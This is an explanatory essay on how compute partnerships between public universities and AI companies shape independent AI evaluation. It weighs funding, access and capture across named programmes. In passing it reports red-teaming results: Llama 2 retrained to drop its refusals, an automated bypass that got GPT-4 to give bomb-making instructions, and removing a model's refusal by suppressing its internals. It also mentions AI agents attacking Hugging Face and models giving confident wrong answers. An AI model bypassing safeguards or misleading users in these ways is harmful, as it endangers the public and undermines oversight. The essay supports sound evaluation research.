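# How public university compute partnerships affect independent AI evaluation research

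## What the partnerships provide and what independent evaluation needs

In a public university compute partnership, a state university obtains computing power, or the use of AI models, from an outside supplier, usually a technology company and sometimes a state programme with technology companies as partners. Independent AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems by people who choose their own questions and methods and publish what they find, without undue influence from the developer or the supplier of the resources. Some of the companies that build the most capable models also give universities the means to study them. This help might strengthen independent testing by making possible experiments that a campus could not otherwise afford, or it might make the testers dependent on the company whose product they are testing.

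A computer scientist at Texas A&M, a public university, might want to test how often OpenAI's newest model produces dangerous chemistry instructions in Vietnamese compared with English. The university has API credits from OpenAI, which are prepaid use of models that run on the company's own machines. In *Generative AI Research for Education (GAIRE)* (2025), a call for proposals, the Texas A&M Institute of Data Science (TAMIDS) offered up to ten projects $5,000 each in these credits. The institute excluded research unrelated to "Generative AI Literacy", gave winners one year to spend the credits, and put their use under OpenAI's standard business agreement. The chemistry test would probably not qualify, though a classroom exercise in spotting a chatbot's mistakes probably would. The scientist could find the money elsewhere, but would still have to run the test on OpenAI's machines, through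 an account that OpenAI can close.

### What a test involves

To evaluate an AI model, a tester picks a property to measure, writes tasks that would reveal it, and runs the model on each task several times, because the same question can draw different answers. People or another model then score the answers, and the tester reports how often they showed the property. Asking 300 questions five times in each of two languages takes 3,000 runs. Some evaluations measure what a model can do. In others, known as red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

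*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those who can use their own judgement over methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. The definition also requires the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough institutional continuity to sustain the work. By this definition, a team that can publish freely but relies on compute credits that may not last is only partly independent, as is a team with excellent machines and a restrictive contract.

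In practice the definition comes down to five abilities:

- **Choosing the target.** The evaluator can pick which model to test, and for what, without the provider's approval. The literacy rule at Texas A&M is a limit of this sort, though a mild one, since it restricts one pot of credits and leaves the faculty free to do the work with other money.
- **Running and repeating the tests.** This includes hostile tests, which an evaluator should be able to run without putting future access at risk.
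- **Interpreting the results.** In a July 2025 exercise by a network of government AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institutes' instruments scored the answers. Adan and colleagues note that automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the last of which was the language Kenya had contributed.
- **Publishing.** The findings come out whether or not they flatter the developer.
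- **Continuing when a new model appears.** The team behind IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, pieced its computing together from five short-term sources and applied separately for each. A result about last year's model loses much of its value once the company has replaced that model.

This definition depends heavily on the word "undue", which Adan and colleagues interpret partly by looking at who can withdraw the resources. If the evaluator controls the resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will, they count the evaluator as holding authority over the infrastructure. A philanthropic grant meets this condition, while credits from a provider count as partial control. The rule seems sensible, but it covers only the funded period. A foundation can also decline to renew a grant, and a researcher who hopes for a second one may be careful around the foundation's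 interests. A developer's credits differ from a grant because the developer can withdraw them and may also be the subject of the evaluation.

### Open and closed models

How much a researcher can learn depends on the kind of model and the level of access. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model, and keep the same version indefinitely. A closed model stays on machines belonging to its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders can only send it requests.

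Black-box access means sending requests and reading replies. It suits the chemistry question above, which concerns what an ordinary user could get out of the product. White-box access also lets the researcher inspect or change the model's internals. For instance, a researcher could find the internal activity that accompanies a refusal, suppress it, and see whether the model still refuses. Some properties are very hard to establish from outside, since a model that lacks a dangerous ability can give the same answers as one that has it but does not use it. Developers sometimes offer intermediate access, such as fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples) without access to the weights.

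AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluation that Adan and colleagues draw on, sets open-ended querying as the minimum level of access and access to model internals as the ideal. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would meet all of its conditions. One of their cases is Uhura, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that the African research community Masakhane designed. Masakhane's researchers tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI. The researchers controlled the design, but the arrangement did not allow white-box work, and no record shows whether they could renew the credits.

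The American public radio programme Marketplace (2025) reported that EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built its own models from the ground up to study how to stop a model from giving users instructions for a bioweapon. Outsiders could not open up commercial frontier models for this kind of research because all of them were closed to some extent. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told Marketplace that she strongly believes in research that needs no permission, help or money from the large technology companies. Yet the group runs on grants and donated cloud services, which suggests that it is easier for researchers to avoid relying on the developer of the model they are testing than to avoid donated computing.

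The support a researcher needs depends on the experiment. Black-box tests of a closed model require credits, or money to buy the same access. White-box work on an open-weight model requires processors, and it hardly matters who owns them as long as the researcher controls them. For white-box work on a closed model, credits and processors are not enough, because the developer must also agree to give access to the model's internals. Without that agreement, even a university with a very large cluster could not do this work on the closed model its students use every day.

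### The forms of partnership

Universities tend to call all of the arrangements below "partnerships" in their announcements, but the arrangements differ considerably in what the university ends up with.

The simplest partnership is a gift of hardware. A photograph in *UC San Diego's Data Science Institute Is Teaching Machines to Think* (2025), a blog post, shows members of the university's Hao Lab with a machine donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Once a university has accepted a machine like that, the donor can't turn it off. With credits, the provider can still cut off access. At Texas A&M, the university's Technology Services office issues the access keys, but the models stay with OpenAI. University rules also keep regulated student and health records out of the service, which excludes some realistic tests.

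Universities buy campus licences, often at a discount. The University of California's licence with OpenAI runs from December 1, 2026 to December 1, 2027 and costs $1.2 million a year, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). It covers all students and faculty, mainly for everyday use in study and work. In a sponsored research agreement, a company pays for a defined piece of research under terms on ownership, confidentiality and publication. A consortium may combine several of these arrangements.

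Public clusters vary too. CENIC AIR is a shared network of processors across more than 20 California campuses. The campuses own their equipment, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) runs the network with CENIC, the nonprofit behind the state's research and education network. It had 1,044 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) in March 2026, according to SDSC (2026). Other public ventures include California's CalCompute, New York's Empire AI and the federal National AI Research Resource.

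| Form | Who owns the machines | Who can withdraw them | Office that usually signs | Dated example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware gift | The university | Nobody outside it, though the donor need not replace old machines | Gift or development office | NVIDIA hardware at UC San Diego's Hao Lab, in a post of May 2025 |
| Cloud or API credits | The provider | The provider; credits also expire | IT or procurement; sometimes the researcher accepts online terms | Texas A&M's literacy projects, call of late 2025 |
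| Campus licence | The AI company or its cloud host | The company, within the contract; either side at renewal | Procurement, IT or the system's central office | University of California and OpenAI, from December 2026 |
| Sponsored research agreement | Usually the university, for equipment it buys with the money | The sponsor, under a termination clause | Sponsored research office | Closest case: projects at Michigan with OpenAI money, from autumn 2025 |
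| Company consortium | Depends on each component | The company, component by component | Varies; often the research vice president's office | NextGenAI, March 2025 |
| State-funded institute or shared cluster | The state, a host university or the member campuses | The legislature, through the budget, or the host | University leadership, with the state or host body | CENIC AIR, as of March 2026 |

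The signatures column gives the usual practice, though campuses differ. The signing office matters because a procurement office negotiates price and data protection, while a sponsored research office is used to negotiating the right to publish. The sponsored research office may never see an agreement that arrives as a software purchase or a gift.

### NextGenAI

The best-known consortium of this kind is NextGenAI. In *Introducing NextGenAI* (March 4, 2025), OpenAI committed $50 million in research grants, computing funds and API access to 15 institutions. Eleven are American universities or university systems. The University of Georgia's *UGA joins NextGenAI consortium to accelerate AI innovation, education* lists its fellow members as private (Caltech, Duke, Harvard, Howard and MIT) or public (the California State University system, Michigan, Mississippi, Ohio State and Texas A&M). Georgia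 is also public, which brings the number of public members to six. The other four institutions are the University of Oxford, Sciences Po in Paris, Boston Children's Hospital and the Boston Public Library.

OpenAI seems to have picked the members. Harvard's vice provost for research wrote that the company "approached us", according to Chen and Im in the Harvard Crimson, and the University of Mississippi's *UM Joins International Collective to Advance AI in Education, Research* (2025) also describes an invitation.

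An even split would give each member about $3.3 million, but OpenAI's announcement does not break the total down by member or into cash and credits. The division between cash and credits matters more, because cash can buy computing from anyone, while credits at list price probably cost OpenAI less than their face value and can be used only for OpenAI's models. The previous autumn, the University of Georgia, one of the members, had won a separate five-year grant from the Institute of Education Sciences, a federal research agency. That grant was worth $10 million, a fifth of the whole consortium's budget.

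Of the nine examples of members' work that OpenAI gave at the launch, only one included work related to safety. That example, from Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital, was mainly about faster diagnosis of rare diseases, but it included improving "AI alignment with human values in medical decision-making". Ohio State was applying AI to health, manufacturing, energy and agriculture, and Duke was studying which sciences stand to gain most from AI. Oxford's Bodleian Library was transcribing rare texts, and the Boston Public Library was digitising public-domain material. MIT's students and faculty would train and fine-tune their own models, while Howard, Mississippi and Texas A&M planned work on teaching, curricula or general university use.

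Only one of the nine examples mentions alignment, and none consists of testing a model for safety. This count isn't a reliable measure of how the money was divided, because OpenAI presented the nine as a few examples, chose them for a launch, and left out Michigan, where the terms were broader. The examples are better evidence that OpenAI wanted the consortium to be known for faster research and wider use of AI.

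### Michigan's agreement

The University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* lists four components: API credits, money for high-performance computing, research grants for faculty, and a framework for joint projects with OpenAI. The computing money is the most interesting for an evaluator because the university can spend it with a provider of its choice. By the rule Adan and colleagues use, that money looks more like a grant, whereas the credits remain only partly under the university's control. A Michigan researcher could use the money to rent processors from an unrelated company and do white-box work on an open-weight model, but it would not give the researcher the same access to OpenAI's closed models.

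Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, reproduces the university's 2025 call for proposals. The call invited work on "new methods for evaluating advanced AI algorithms and systems" and on making AI development safe and beneficial. The university expected to fund five small projects, at up to $50,000 each in general research funds, and two medium ones at up to $100,000 each. The first stage would therefore provide at most $450,000, plus computing funds and credits. The website's own summary gives $150,000 per project, which does not match the call. The caps included the university's overhead, at 56% of direct costs. If the full rate applied, a $50,000 project had about $32,000 for the research itself, which might cover part of a graduate student's costs for a year.

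A committee of Michigan faculty and staff drew up a shortlist and discussed it with OpenAI's representatives. The committee and OpenAI then chose the projects jointly. One criterion was how well a proposal would "leverage OpenAI collaboration", including access to the company's frontier models.

For most research, this is an ordinary way to run a company-funded programme. But when a project tests OpenAI's own models, the developer has a vote on whether the test gets this money, which falls short of letting evaluators choose a target without the provider's approval. The collaboration criterion could favour a study of OpenAI's newest model, which makes heavy use of access to it, over a study that compares several companies' models or uses only open weights, which makes less. This is not evidence that OpenAI ever turned down a critical proposal, and a scientist without an award could still seek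 other funding. The call, as Granted AI reproduces it, contains no terms on publication or confidentiality.

At Texas A&M, a committee appointed by the institute's director selects the projects, and OpenAI has no stated role. The call covers only AI literacy, so evaluators there have a narrower choice of topics than they had at Michigan, where OpenAI took part in the selection.

### The consortium since its launch

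OpenAI promised updates as its partners made progress, but later public information has come mainly from the members. The Michigan projects were to begin in autumn 2025 and last 12 months, so the first round should be over by now. Drepaul's *U-M joins new OpenAI initiative to advance AI research and education* reports that Michael Wellman, the computer scientist who leads Michigan's side, hoped for further rounds if the collaboration went well. Texas A&M was still taking proposals in December 2025, nine months after the launch. It planned to announce awards by December 19, so those credits expire about now.

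OpenAI's more recent university news has mostly been about access for students and staff. *Australian universities are creating AI-native graduates*, from November 5, 2026, describes collaborations that bring the company's tools into teaching at UNSW Sydney, the University of Sydney and others. Under the University of California licence, which followed two weeks later, campuses will teach researchers how to check AI-produced work. That skill is useful, but it is very different from testing the model for dangerous behaviour. A campus licence can give hundreds of thousands of people access to a model without adding to the budget for evaluating it.

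### What is different about a public university

NextGenAI treats Michigan and Harvard as members of the same kind. In three respects they are not.

Public universities depend partly on state budgets, which legislatures can cut, so cheap or free access to compute is attractive. Budget pressure can also push them to own more of their compute. LAist's *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that the University of California and the state's community colleges are discussing an expansion of their own AI alternatives, to save money and avoid data security risks. Neither motive has much to do with independent evaluation, though machines bought for those reasons could be used for it.

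Public universities are also subject to open-records laws, which mostly don't cover private ones. These laws generally let anyone request a state university's contracts and correspondence, with exceptions that often cover trade secrets and some research material. Outsiders therefore have a better chance of learning what a public university has agreed to, as with the California State University system's contract with OpenAI. But the laws can also make companies warier of giving public universities confidential information about their models.

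As part of their public mission, state universities do a good deal of work for state and local government. Georgia's faculty, for example, assess cybersecurity threats to the state's county governments. Officials who need advice about an AI system may turn to the same faculty, and the system's maker may be the university's supplier. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued one such supplier, OpenAI, on November 16, 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by failing to secure its models. According to the Daily Bruin, the suit followed a cyberattack in July in which around 700 of the company's AI agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three days after the suit, the state's university system announced its licence with OpenAI.

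The university's Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, had raised concerns beforehand. Susannah Scott, who chairs its Academic Council, wrote in October that the council did not oppose AI or the plan to give researchers access to it. After the announcement, she wrote again that the university had gone ahead without properly consulting the Senate, which learned of the final decision one hour before the public did.

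## The case that partnerships strengthen independent evaluation

University leaders who defend these partnerships usually begin by citing a shortage of computing hardware. In late 2024 Russell Wald, executive director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, was in Washington asking congressional staff to support public computing for academics. Wald said in TheWrap's *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They're Fighting To Change That* that American universities "could not build a version of ChatGPT right now", even if they pooled everything they had. Stanford had about 300 GPUs, while Microsoft was aiming for 1.8 million.

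Testing ChatGPT takes far less computing than building it, so this comparison exaggerates what an evaluator lacks. The computing available to a single researcher is a more useful measure. In a survey from April 2024, *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) found that the typical academic could use four GPUs for days at a time. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), which still relies on the 2024 figures, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. These numbers are rough because the survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and people short of machines may have been more likely to answer it.

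### From more compute to better evaluation

A researcher with only four GPUs cannot run some tests. A model's parameters usually take up two bytes each, so an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters needs about 800 gigabytes of memory to run. Four data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each provide 320. The researcher can compress the model until it fits, but the compressed version may behave differently from the original. The other option is to test a smaller model and hope the results also apply to the larger one. With enough donated hardware, the researcher could test the full model.

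Researchers who test closed models are short of money. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits through its Researcher Access Program, and says it especially wants to help people with limited financial and institutional resources. Its suggested topics include how people could misuse its models and how the models behave under hostile inputs. If the Vietnamese chemistry test cost five cents a run, its 3,000 runs would cost $150, so even a small award could be enough for a doctoral student with no budget.

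Academics want free access. A newer OpenAI programme, which gives researchers a year of ChatGPT, drew more than 13,000 applications in its first wave, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). Most of those applicants probably want to use ChatGPT as a research tool rather than study it.

Supporters compare evaluations done with donated resources to the likely alternative, which is often no outside evaluation. The company would still test its own model, but Nithya Ruff wrote in *From Campus to Community Part 3* (2026) that the public has "no reason to trust a grade a vendor assigns itself". Ruff, who chairs the board of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, thinks companies can fund long-term safety research because universities provide the neutral oversight that makes its findings credible.

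The argument that an evaluation run on donated compute is better than none is convincing when the evaluation finds a problem. If a team using donated credits shows that a model gives out dangerous instructions, the flaw is real no matter who paid for the compute, and others can repeat the test. The argument is weaker when the evaluation finds no problem. If the team avoided the hardest questions, a clean result could be worse than no result, because a regulator might rely on it.

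University careers partly protect evaluation results from donor influence. Tenured professors keep their salaries if a donor leaves, and reviewers at journals and conferences usually have no stake in the donor. Doctoral students need publications, so a supervisor who shelves an awkward finding harms the student. Critical work can also advance a researcher's career. A broad study of toxicity, bias, privacy and other weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT models won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page lists the study among its supported papers.

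But these protections cover researchers' salaries and manuscripts better than their access to compute. A company can still decline to renew a tenured professor's compute credits, and the students and postdocs who run many of the experiments don't have tenure. Peer reviewers who check a paper for mistakes also can't tell whether its authors left out the most damaging test.

The last part of the argument is that researchers have many possible donors, so no single donor can dictate to them. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), describes academics who combine campus clusters, company cloud grants and time on the internal machines of firms like Google, Meta and NVIDIA. Ruff goes further, proposing that companies support research through foundations, whose neutral rules on intellectual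 property reduce conflicts of interest.

Having several donors helps researchers keep access to processors, since a researcher who annoys one supplier can run the same experiment on another's chips. It helps much less with closed models, because a team that loses access to a model can regain it only from the developer or a licensed host.

### What donated resources have produced

The best-documented donated cluster belongs to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in the United States. It gives people working on AI safety free access to 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, 64 times what the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use. CAIS lists seven faculty members at American public universities among its users: two at Berkeley and one each at Illinois, UC Santa Cruz, Massachusetts Amherst, Wisconsin and Maryland.

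By the end of 2024, about 350 researchers had used the cluster and produced 109 papers, 77 of them that year, according to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in *AISN #45* (2024). The papers had received more than 4,000 citations. These are the organisation's own figures, and they cover much more than evaluation. Some of the papers propose defences, and at least two are about software security, such as detecting Android malware. CAIS itself argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks mostly track a model's general capability. The number of safety papers is therefore a poor measure of how much researchers have learned about safety.

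*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers, surveyed 229 first authors, and reported that work with more computing tends to be cited more. This is hard to interpret, because compute may make research better, or well-equipped groups may also have better-known authors.

HarmBench, a standard set of red-teaming tests that CAIS released in 2024, is better evidence of usefulness. The American and British AI safety institutes relied on it when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But CAIS doesn't sell AI models, so it loses nothing when a paper criticizes one. Its record is good evidence that free compute helps evaluators, but much weaker evidence that compute from the companies under test does. CAIS has also restricted access to its cluster, and now accepts new outside applicants only if they hold a safety grant from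 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

Carnegie Mellon, a private university, obtained a large GPU cluster in the cloud of Google, a company that makes leading models. Zico Kolter, who heads the university's machine learning department, expected the cluster to support "large-scale evaluations to truly understand AI's current and future capabilities". Few, if any, academic users have stated the case for partnerships more directly. Brad Hoffman, a director at the Google division that supplies the cluster, called better access to computing "essential for fostering research innovation". In its announcement, the university said it had "acquired" the cluster, so part or all of it may have been an ordinary purchase. It did not give the number of GPUs or the price, or name any evaluation that researchers had run on the machines.

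Arizona State, a public university, received a multimillion-dollar gift of AI chips from Intel in 2026. The gift will increase the university's processing power up to tenfold, according to the university's *ASU supercharges AI research capabilities thanks to technology donation*. The chips are in a nearby data centre, where staff can use them to run open-weight models, including Google's Gemma, and the university says it can fully protect and manage its data there. Sean Dudley, head of the university's research technology office, said the chips would serve thousands more users of generative AI and free its older GPUs for other heavy computing work.

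These are good conditions for an evaluator because Intel is mainly a chipmaker and Google can't switch off a copy of Gemma on the university's machines. But the examples in the announcement are medical imaging and teaching, not safety testing. The closest example to an evaluation is a class in which students tested the donor's kind of product by comparing the speed of AI accelerators like Intel's with that of GPUs. The gift makes safety evaluation possible, but someone at Arizona State still has to decide to do it and find the staff time.

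### Critical papers with company support

The strongest evidence for this view is that researchers with company support have published results the companies would not have welcomed. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested web agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites. The team came from Ohio State and Berkeley, both public universities. OpenAI and others had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a popular benchmark. Xue and colleagues wrote a crude program that could only search Google and open a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks, so the benchmark was evidently too easy.

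The researchers then assembled 300 harder tasks on 136 live websites and tested six agents, which they told not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator succeeded 61% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 agent 56%. The other four, including the previous Claude agent, scored 28% to 31%, and three of those did slightly worse than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Companies have since replaced these systems, but the paper showed that a widely quoted measure of progress had been badly inflated.

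The paper acknowledges gifts from Amazon, Cisco and Orby AI, an automation start-up. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, so one donor had a stake in an agent that scored 29%. But the computing came from the Ohio Supercomputer Center, a public facility, and the federal government paid for part of the research. Ohio State had joined OpenAI's NextGenAI a month earlier, but the acknowledgements do not mention OpenAI. The paper shows that researchers can accept company gifts and still criticize the industry, though not what happens when a donor supplies the credits for a test of its own model.

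Two papers from Spain come closer to that situation. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM. Most of the team was at the Universitat Politècnica de València, a public university. They gave the models tasks including sums, anagrams, and questions on geography and science, using 15 phrasings, and marked each answer as correct, wrong or avoided. The newer models got more answers right, but were also much more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where an early model would have avoided the question. People checking the answers often missed these errors. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

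The Valencia study appeared in Nature in September 2024. Six months later, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) acknowledged research access to several OpenAI models and support through a Microsoft research grant programme. Its other funders included the Valencian regional government and a research chair at the same university. The unflattering Nature paper does not seem to have stopped OpenAI from giving evaluators in Valencia access to its models. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI may have agreed to the access before that paper came out.

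Company money has also supported critical topics more recently. The researcher who started the project behind *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on detecting biases that language models fail to mention, held a safety grant from OpenAI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for "independent safety and alignment research". Its priorities include safety evaluation, and the first fellows are now partway through it.

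The CAIS cluster has supported harsher tests. One group spent a few hundred dollars retraining Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. Another, which included Kolter, found an automated way to bypass the safeguards on GPT-4 and other systems and got them to produce bomb-making instructions. Meta and OpenAI had good reason to dislike these results, but neither company provided the cluster.

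A direct test of this view would be a case where a public university used a company's credits to examine that company's model and published a damaging result. Each of these papers has some of those features. Together they show that company support doesn't make criticism impossible, but they can't show how often it makes criticism less likely.

### Studies that nobody began

All of this evidence comes from existing papers, so it can't show how many critical studies researchers abandoned or never considered. A student might drop a test because a supervisor is worried about next year's compute credits, or a team might never think of the test because its credits came with a call for literacy projects.

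J. Nathan Matias, a communication researcher at Cornell, takes the objection further in *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms*, calling the company's grants on AI and mental health "the perfect corporate action to make sure we don't find the answers for years". If so, a grant programme could slow a field's progress even if every paper it funded was honest. Matias may be right about mental health, but the claim is a prediction about research that hasn't happened, so it is as hard to check as the optimists' claim.

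Defenders of partnerships can reply that lost studies must be weighed against those that donations make possible. If donated compute lets twenty teams run tests and five of them avoid the donor's model, the public still gets fifteen evaluations it would otherwise lack. Researchers with no tie to the donor can evaluate its model instead. This is a good reply as long as enough researchers remain outside the partnership and the five missing studies aren't the most important ones. It is weaker when a whole state university system relies on one company.

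Nobody has the data to settle whether these partnerships strengthen independent evaluation. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics AI access or computing, six of them run by AI companies. Seven of the ten reported no measure of use or results beyond, at most, the number of awards. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how many evaluations the donations led to, let alone how many they discouraged.

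Researchers also abandon studies for reasons unrelated to donors. Lavinda had won a 25-seat AI workspace for a research team and asked the university's IT department whether the team could use it. Eighteen days later, the department had sent only an automatic ticket. A survey of abandoned projects would have to separate cases like this from cases where someone feared offending a company.

OpenAI's waiting list for free ChatGPT access could provide a fairer comparison. A researcher could match academics who received access with similar applicants still waiting, and see whether the first group later publishes less criticism of OpenAI's models. Only OpenAI has the full list of applicants, though, so the study would need its help.

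## The case that partnerships constrain independent evaluation

Critics of university partnerships think the main problem is relying on a company's help, which they believe affects research even when nobody interferes with any paper. Meredith Whittaker, who once led a research group at Google and now leads the Signal Foundation, made the best-known case for this view in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021).

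In an essay, Whittaker argues that AI's celebrated advances came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, not from new scientific ideas. Because a few companies own these resources, academics who want to study current AI depend on those companies, which can then influence both the direction of research and what the public knows about their products. Whittaker compares their position to that of the US military during the Cold War, when military influence shaped academic research and dissenters were punished. The essay describes "a web of conflicted relationships that threaten academic freedom".

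Adan and colleagues argue that researchers who rely on the industry's machines and models already have a reason to avoid results that could jeopardize their future access, so nobody has to censor them. They call this structural capture. In a 2025 article in The Conversation, Chris Wegemer raised related concerns about universities' rush into AI.

The argument applies less well to evaluation than to model-building. In social media posts, Whittaker wrote that academics must either pay full price for access or get it cheaply "by yoking yourself to Big Tech", and that none of them can afford full price. Whittaker's example was the cost of training a model. The Vietnamese chemistry test might cost only $150 at full price, which many professors could afford, but they would still need an account that the developer can close. For evaluators, the argument should rest more on access to closed models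 than on computing power.

*The steep cost of capture* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the essay, objects that the old technology giants aren't the only companies that can build these models, since newer ones such as OpenAI and Anthropic can too. It concedes that this doesn't make researchers any less dependent on the industry's goodwill.

Depending on a partner for compute could constrain an evaluator in four ways. A contract could forbid the work, or the researcher could avoid it for fear of losing access. Researchers could also gradually shift towards questions that suit the available resources, and a university that has publicized the partnership could have its own reasons to avoid embarrassing the partner. Each needs its own evidence, since researchers could fear losing access even if the contract allows the work.

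### Restrictions in the contract

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. Companies write these terms to stop misuse, but they apply equally to a scientist who asks for dangerous chemistry instructions to measure how often the model refuses.

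A contract can also leave researchers free to publish but withhold the data that matters. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which Meta, the owner of Instagram, gives four academic labs data about its teenage users. The labs may not request the specific content the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems, against 3.3% for other teenagers. The four labs could not make this discovery under their agreement.

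If the constraint on evaluators comes from contracts, those contracts should contain restrictive clauses. An open-records request to a public university would often produce them. Papers might also leave out the partner's model for no scientific reason, or be released long after the draft is finished. Researchers should also behave differently once a university negotiates the clauses out. If the contracts contain no such clauses, this explanation is wrong, at least for the universities that signed them.

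### Fear of losing access

Suppose a lab gets $50,000 a year in credits from a developer, and the professor puts the chance of losing them after a damaging paper at one in ten. Publishing then has an expected cost of $5,000 in next year's credits, plus the risk that a doctoral student can't finish a thesis. Toning the paper down does the lab almost no visible harm. The professor's guess alone creates an incentive to do so, even if the developer makes no threat and doesn't intend to cut anyone off.

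*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the same pressure on outside assessors, who need good relations with developers to get access to future models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few leading companies. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators a place inside their labs, with access like that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues already see tensions over publishing the findings. Evaluators with that much access probably have more to lose than a professor who receives compute credits.

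Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They also wrote that many researchers wait to see what happens to others before starting similar work, and that cautious ones may share sensitive findings only with close contacts. This part of their paper is based on informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it is decent evidence that experienced evaluators fear such suspensions, but it can't show how common the fear is.

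Funders have sometimes given universities reason to fear losing funding. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding from an annual conference at the University of Toronto, a public university, after law students there helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

A professor who drops a test for fear of losing a company's compute credits has no reason to write down why, and a records request can't recover a decision that someone made alone. Evidence of this self-censorship would have to be indirect. Teams that rely on a company's credits would publish fewer damaging results about its models than about its rivals' models, and teams that paid for their own compute would show a smaller gap. Critical papers would come mostly from people with no access to lose, or would appear after a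 partnership ended. If funded teams are as critical of the donor's model as other teams are, that would be strong evidence against this mechanism.

### Questions that suit the resources

Researchers may study what a partner would prefer even if they aren't afraid of the partner. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that academics who need grants adjust their questions to what a funder seems likely to support, and that this can happen without the funder intending it. The Texas A&M credits are a small example, since a professor who wins a one-year award for AI literacy will probably spend the year on that topic.

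Companies can get a similar result by choosing whom to support. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". A company picks the scientists in a varied field whose methods or views already favour it, and then leaves them alone. In their example, drug companies funded only those heart researchers whose methods tended to find that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. With that money, these researchers often rose to the top of their field without having to fake a result.

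Company-supported research can also move attention from a product to its users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to fossil fuel companies that sponsored work on carbon footprints, and to Google, Facebook and Twitter, which funded or helped with studies of how to nudge users away from sharing undesirable content. AI literacy projects could have a similar effect, because a class on spotting a chatbot's mistakes presents them as something for students to manage. Even many good classes of this kind would give the public little information about how often the chatbot is wrong.

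A long list of publications is weak evidence that a funder leaves researchers free. In 1986 the tobacco industry's research council boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers, yet most of its funding went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, according to Abdalla and Abdalla. This happened even though medicine had peer review throughout. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the comparison with technology companies is imperfect. Documents from litigation exposed the tobacco companies' motives, but when they wrote, no lawsuit had produced similar documents about technology companies' academic funding.

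Influence on which questions researchers choose, like fear, leaves no written record, and it may be even harder to detect because the researchers themselves may not notice it. Each paper can look fine on its own, so the influence has to be looked for across many papers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites work showing that AI research increasingly concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods, especially when companies take part. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that industry-linked studies of social media lean towards certain topics.

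One sign that a compute partnership constrains researchers would be a change in their topics after the credits arrive. A campus might produce more outside tests of the partner's chatbot and fewer studies of any model's internals, or more work on teaching and less on dangerous behaviour. Longpre and colleagues suggest another sign, that evaluators may test mild attacks that produce text and avoid more offensive ones that produce images. Topics change for many reasons, so a study would need to compare researchers who received credits with similar ones who did not. A list of rejected proposals would also help, if one were available.

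### A university that has advertised its partner

In February 2025, California State University (Cal State) agreed to give its campuses ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for educational institutions. OpenAI (2025) advertised the agreement as the largest deployment of ChatGPT to date, covering more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff and faculty. The system's chancellor, Mildred García, told a press conference that no other university system was doing anything on this scale. If a Cal State professor had shown a month later that ChatGPT gave students dangerous medical advice, the university would have had to explain why it had provided the chatbot to them.

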